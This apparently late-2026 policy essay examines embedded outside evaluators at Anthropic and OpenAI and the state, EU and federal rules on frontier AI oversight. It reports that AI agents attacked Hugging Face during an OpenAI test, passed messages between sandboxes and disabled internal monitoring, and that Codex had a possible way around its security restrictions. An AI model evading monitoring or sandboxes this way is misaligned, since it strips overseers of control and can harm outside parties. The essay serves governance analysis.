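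Apollo also can't publish a claim on a staff member's word alone. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August, for example, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a two-week gap in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

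This rule has some merit, because engineers can misremember, and an informal remark about a system they don't run is poor evidence. A formal statement may also be worth more than a remark, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to it. But the rule lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report whenever no document proves it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn what it was.

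### How the terms compare with the minimum conditions

This table sets the letter's main conditions against the terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** no ownership by the company or other significant business with it | METR is a nonprofit; evaluators shouldn't own Anthropic shares | Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI; the protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
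| **Payment:** nothing that depends on the findings | Evaluators shouldn't depend on Anthropic financially; any fee is unclear | Unclear |
| **Access:** like that of highly privileged employees | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, apart from customer data, privileged information and architecture | Only agreed claims, models, periods and staff |
| **Publication:** findings and evidence, after redactions on limited grounds | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise | Two reports; redactions may remove evidence; staff statements need proof or attestation |
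| **Protection from interference:** no retaliation, and funding that survives bad findings | No known guarantee of future access or funding | A procedure for disputes, but no known guarantee of future access or funding |

METR's terms come close to the letter's on access and publication. Apollo's are weaker on both, and Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. The last row is the most worrying for either company's evaluators, because a company that can end the arrangement after a harsh report can discourage such reports without a veto.

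The letter's request for direct access to the board could matter a great deal at OpenAI. Apollo's team will probably know more about some dangers than the Safety and Security Committee, which has no publicly known staff. It is unclear whether Apollo may take an urgent finding directly to the committee or must wait for its report.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which outside evaluators to let in, so an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be tactful. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and was a US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

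There is some direct evidence of this effect. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the attack on Hugging Face. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the report lost nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions, and they stood by their findings. Their candour counts in their favour, but the case shows that a company can influence a report without breaking any promise about editorial control.

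The companies can fairly say that nobody else is in a position to appoint evaluators yet. The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it hopes to help establish them. Each company could still let a body with less at stake choose its evaluators. Anthropic's trust can already demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the reviewers, and Anthropic could give it the same veto over embedded evaluators. OpenAI could let its Safety and Security Committee choose them.

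Commercial ties are a more specific problem, and Accenture has the clearest ones. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and a dedicated business group would sell services built around it. Accenture therefore earns more if customers trust Claude. The letter's rule against other significant business would disqualify it as an evaluator. It could still pass Anthropic's own test, which bars evaluators from owning Anthropic's shares or depending on the company, because Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic.

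Accenture can supply hundreds of specialists, which nonprofits can't easily do. Faculty had more than 400 and already did safety work for both OpenAI and Anthropic when Accenture announced that it would buy the firm, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A consultancy caught giving a partner an overly favourable evaluation would also lose other clients. These are good reasons to use Faculty for testing that needs many people, but METR or another organisation without such ties should make the final judgment about risk.

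Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests Goodfire cares about staying separate, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

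The letter asks for funding that gives evaluators confidence that they can keep operating after a dispute with a laboratory. For example, all the laboratories could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could distribute the money. A laboratory that disliked a report couldn't then cut the evaluator's income, although it could still deny the evaluator access.

### Six people in a large company

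In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, writes that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which the largest banks always have examiners working inside them. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, so the bank can't choose them or send them away.

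A small team could easily run out of time. The agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If six people divided these among themselves and spent 30 seconds on each, reading the records of that one incident would take each person about 97 hours, or almost two and a half working weeks, and they would miss other things in the meantime.

Evaluators can search with software, including AI, and a small team that chooses well what to examine can find serious problems. Other security specialists quoted alongside Krell were more positive. John Strand called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. Krell would still rather have six evaluators than none. His proposed test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which outsiders can easily check.

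### Is the access what Altman promised?

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism than Anthropic's because Altman had promised access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a story on Boise State Public Radio's website that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

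Evaluators who can read internal messages can learn of a bad decision while there is still time to change it. In June 2026, an evaluator with access to OpenAI staff's conversations might have seen and objected to the advice that the company didn't need to stop the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with access only to one training run and a list of approved people probably wouldn't have heard about it.

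Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, answers that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the claims being tested. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. A narrow assignment does make a company more willing to share records of rewards and unreleased models, and it gives readers a definite claim to check. The list of approved staff could also protect the people on it. In October, OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact at the company for allegedly communicating in the wrong way.

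Given these replies, the agreements are a sensible pilot, but they don't give assessors the kind of access an employee has. An employee who notices something odd can ask the person responsible about it, while assessors who must agree their questions in advance are much less likely to find a problem that neither they nor OpenAI expected.

### Findings so far

By the end of November 2026, neither METR's team at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have published a report on the new work. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was studying the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

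The best evidence about embedding therefore comes from the summer test by METR and Redwood. In three weeks, two visitors, accompanied by OpenAI staff and using computers that never left the premises, found several weaknesses that OpenAI then had to repair. CNA adds that they found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get around security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said that the findings had strengthened its safeguards. The system was new and OpenAI was still expanding it, so anyone who looked would probably have found some faults. But these faults were in the safeguards themselves, and a test of a finished model would probably have missed them.

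The Hugging Face investigation shows that evaluators can get more complete data by staying longer. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they noticed gaps in the data, asked for the rest, and ended up spending six days there over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

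## Laws and government agreements that require internal changes

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and either company could stop once its current agreements end. A law can make such voluntary practices mandatory. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI since 2025. All three laws require companies to publish their own safety rules and allow the state to fine a company that breaks them.

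### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each of them must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include:

- its capability thresholds and safeguards, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
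- its use of third parties to assess risks;
- the protection of unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff;
- its response to safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the framework;
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law sets no safety standard of its own. A company must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it chooses the threshold itself. It must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but could perhaps comply by stating that it rarely uses any.

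The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries, but they give the state some information about internal deployment.

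Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The attorney general could allege many violations, and a lawsuit could expose embarrassing evidence shortly before a stock-market listing. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI appears to rest on older laws, so SB 53's penalties seem to be untested in court.

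### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if they cause death or injury. The third is any harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

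The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only the clause about deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that agents passing messages between sandboxes weren't deceiving anyone. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI fit the clause more closely.

The deadlines could make a large difference. If what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27, when they linked suspicious activity to a test, had been enough to count as an incident, California's 15-day limit would have expired on July 12, the second day of the attack. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the attack began. (All three states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.) These laws don't give the office that receives a report any power to halt a test, but OpenAI might have reconsidered its decision to let the test continue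 if an official had asked about it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry.

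The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of SB 53 and does not ban the release of dangerous models, but it makes some important additions. Companies must describe their practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the companies will pay its costs. They must also register with the office or pay $1,000 a day. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

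New York's office can write regulations and consider requiring more information, such as what a company learned after an incident. The state could therefore expand its reporting requirements as AI changes without passing another law. A specialised office may also notice a vague framework sooner than an attorney general who must watch thousands of other companies.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

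An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the state dropped the requirement before passing the law (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Illinois included one in SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers.

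The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

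Suppose a laboratory's framework promises that its safety team will review every model before staff use it widely.

1. The auditor asks for the records of all nine models that the laboratory used internally that year, and may see them without redactions. The laboratory can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
2. The auditor finds that staff were already using two of the models before the safety team had reviewed them.
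3. The auditor's report must describe this failure, explain it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for the framework have real power.
4. Within 30 days, the laboratory publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

This is close to the internal audit that Schuett proposed in 2023, except that the auditor comes from outside the company and the public can read part of the result. It has the same limitation, since the auditor checks whether the company followed its rules, not whether the rules are good. A company could pass even if its framework let the team that built a model review its own work.

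The state's officials are entitled only to the redacted report, so the firm the laboratory hired may be the only outsider that sees everything. It is also unclear what counts as a financial interest. Accenture, for example, profits from Claude's success without owning any part of Anthropic.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the main duties start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audit in January 2028 |
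| What must the framework do? | Describe the company's approach | Describe its practices in detail | Describe the company's approach |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must an outsider audit it? | No | No | Every year |
| Who receives the reports? | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
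| What is the highest penalty? | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue for it? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to develop enough auditors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed this shortage. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its original version gave developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits.

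That defence would have given companies a reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But if several bodies offered certificates, a laboratory could choose the most lenient body, and one that depended on laboratories' fees might lower its standards to attract business. The state would have to check the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from careless ones.

### Europe's Code of Practice

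The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, covers more of a company's internal organisation. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

The code asks a company to divide responsibility for these risks much as the Three Lines Model does, with a board committee overseeing the arrangement. The company must give enough money, staff, computing power and information to everyone responsible. SB 53, by comparison, lets a company decide what governance it needs.

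The code also requires a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include leaders who take risk seriously, pay that doesn't reward recklessness, and staff who report in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. A company could produce such evidence without changing how its managers behave. Still, a regulator would learn more about staff attitudes, which Arnold considers decisive, from several years of survey results than from a published framework.

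Outside evaluators must also test a model before its release, unless the company shows that the model is as safe as an established one or can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but companies could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta is still bound by the act and must show in another way that it complies.

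The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. No fine against a frontier developer appears to be public yet, though an investigation would probably take longer than the few months since August.

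### The White House Accord

The American government has relied on a voluntary agreement instead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is one page long and lists four layers of oversight:

1. **Controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team:** staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
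3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** an independent body checks the same controls.
4. **A board committee:** independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The last three layers are versions of practices that most experts in the 2023 survey wanted. The board committee probably requires the most change at Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks give their boards no stated power over deployment.

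The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. A company could therefore claim to have fulfilled it by hiring a friendly evaluator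 for a narrow task.

The accord could still gain some force through the state laws. If a signatory wrote the four layers into its published framework, California could fine it for ignoring them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also cover a false claim to have an independent evaluator. Companies must also explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so officials may end up judging them by ones they wrote themselves.

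### Do penalties make companies promise less?

If a state can punish a company for breaking published promises, the company can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. OpenAI's two frameworks fit this pattern, since its promise to stop at the Critical level appears only in the older, voluntary one.

The case doesn't prove that the laws caused the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had loosened their policies before SB 53 passed, and they cited competitors, not legal risk, as the reason. The fines are also too small to explain much by themselves, although lawyers may worry that shareholders or accident victims would use a broken promise as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

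OpenAI may not escape liability by keeping its stronger promises in a separate, older document. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the older document is part of OpenAI's framework, whatever the company calls it. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

A modest promise that a company has to keep can also protect people better than an ambitious one that it can break without penalty. Suppose a laboratory voluntarily promises 60 days of outside testing, but cuts this to 10 whenever a rival is about to release a model. A binding promise of 30 days would provide less testing in quiet periods but three times as much under that pressure.

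That protection disappears if the laboratory can rewrite the promise at the last moment. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently drop a testing requirement on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. The law would be stronger if companies had to announce weaker rules some time before they took effect. A more complete solution is to set minimum requirements that companies can't remove, such as a certain amount of outside testing. The EU's code sets some requirements of this kind, and New York's new office could perhaps do the same.

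### Could federal law replace the state laws?

The Trump administration wants a single federal approach instead of different state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law overriding state AI laws, or the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI.

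Companies have a fair argument for one national rule, since they train a model once and release it everywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed an executive order on reviewing frontier models. But the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties, which reduces the burden of complying with all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same template.

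The states have also prepared for a federal standard. California may let companies follow federal rules on reporting incidents if these are at least about as strict as its own. Illinois also requires any federal substitute to include equivalent independent audits. A federal law that left these conditions in place would spare companies some duplication, while one that cancelled the state laws would leave companies bound by little more than the accord.

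### A self-regulatory body modelled on finance

Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes regulating AI laboratories the way the United States regulates stockbrokers. Brokers belong to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of a government agency. A similar body for AI could require every laboratory to let experts attack a model before its release.

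The main attraction is that the rules would bind all the laboratories at once, so the leader could be careful without losing its lead. The body could also keep up with AI more easily than a legislature could. Its members would fund it, so it could offer salaries close to the industry's, and laboratories would lend it researchers to help write its audit rules.

Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency had to approve. This creates a risk of capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that regulates it. If the accord's six signatories each had a seat, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote them. Borrowed researchers who expect to return to their employers might be reluctant to write rules that would delay those employers' next models. Large companies could also favour rules that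 small competitors can't afford to follow.

Mark answers that every form of regulation can be captured, and that technology companies already have enormous influence through lobbying that the public can't see. A formal body would at least give the government and other outsiders a recognised role. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but a weaker one against an ordinary government regulator, whose board wouldn't reserve seats for the companies.

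A supervising agency could reduce the risk if it had the power to reject the body's rules, write its own and inspect laboratories directly. Congress would also have to make membership compulsory, because otherwise a laboratory could leave when a rule became expensive. The companies already write standards together at the accord's regular meetings, but membership is voluntary and no agency supervises them.
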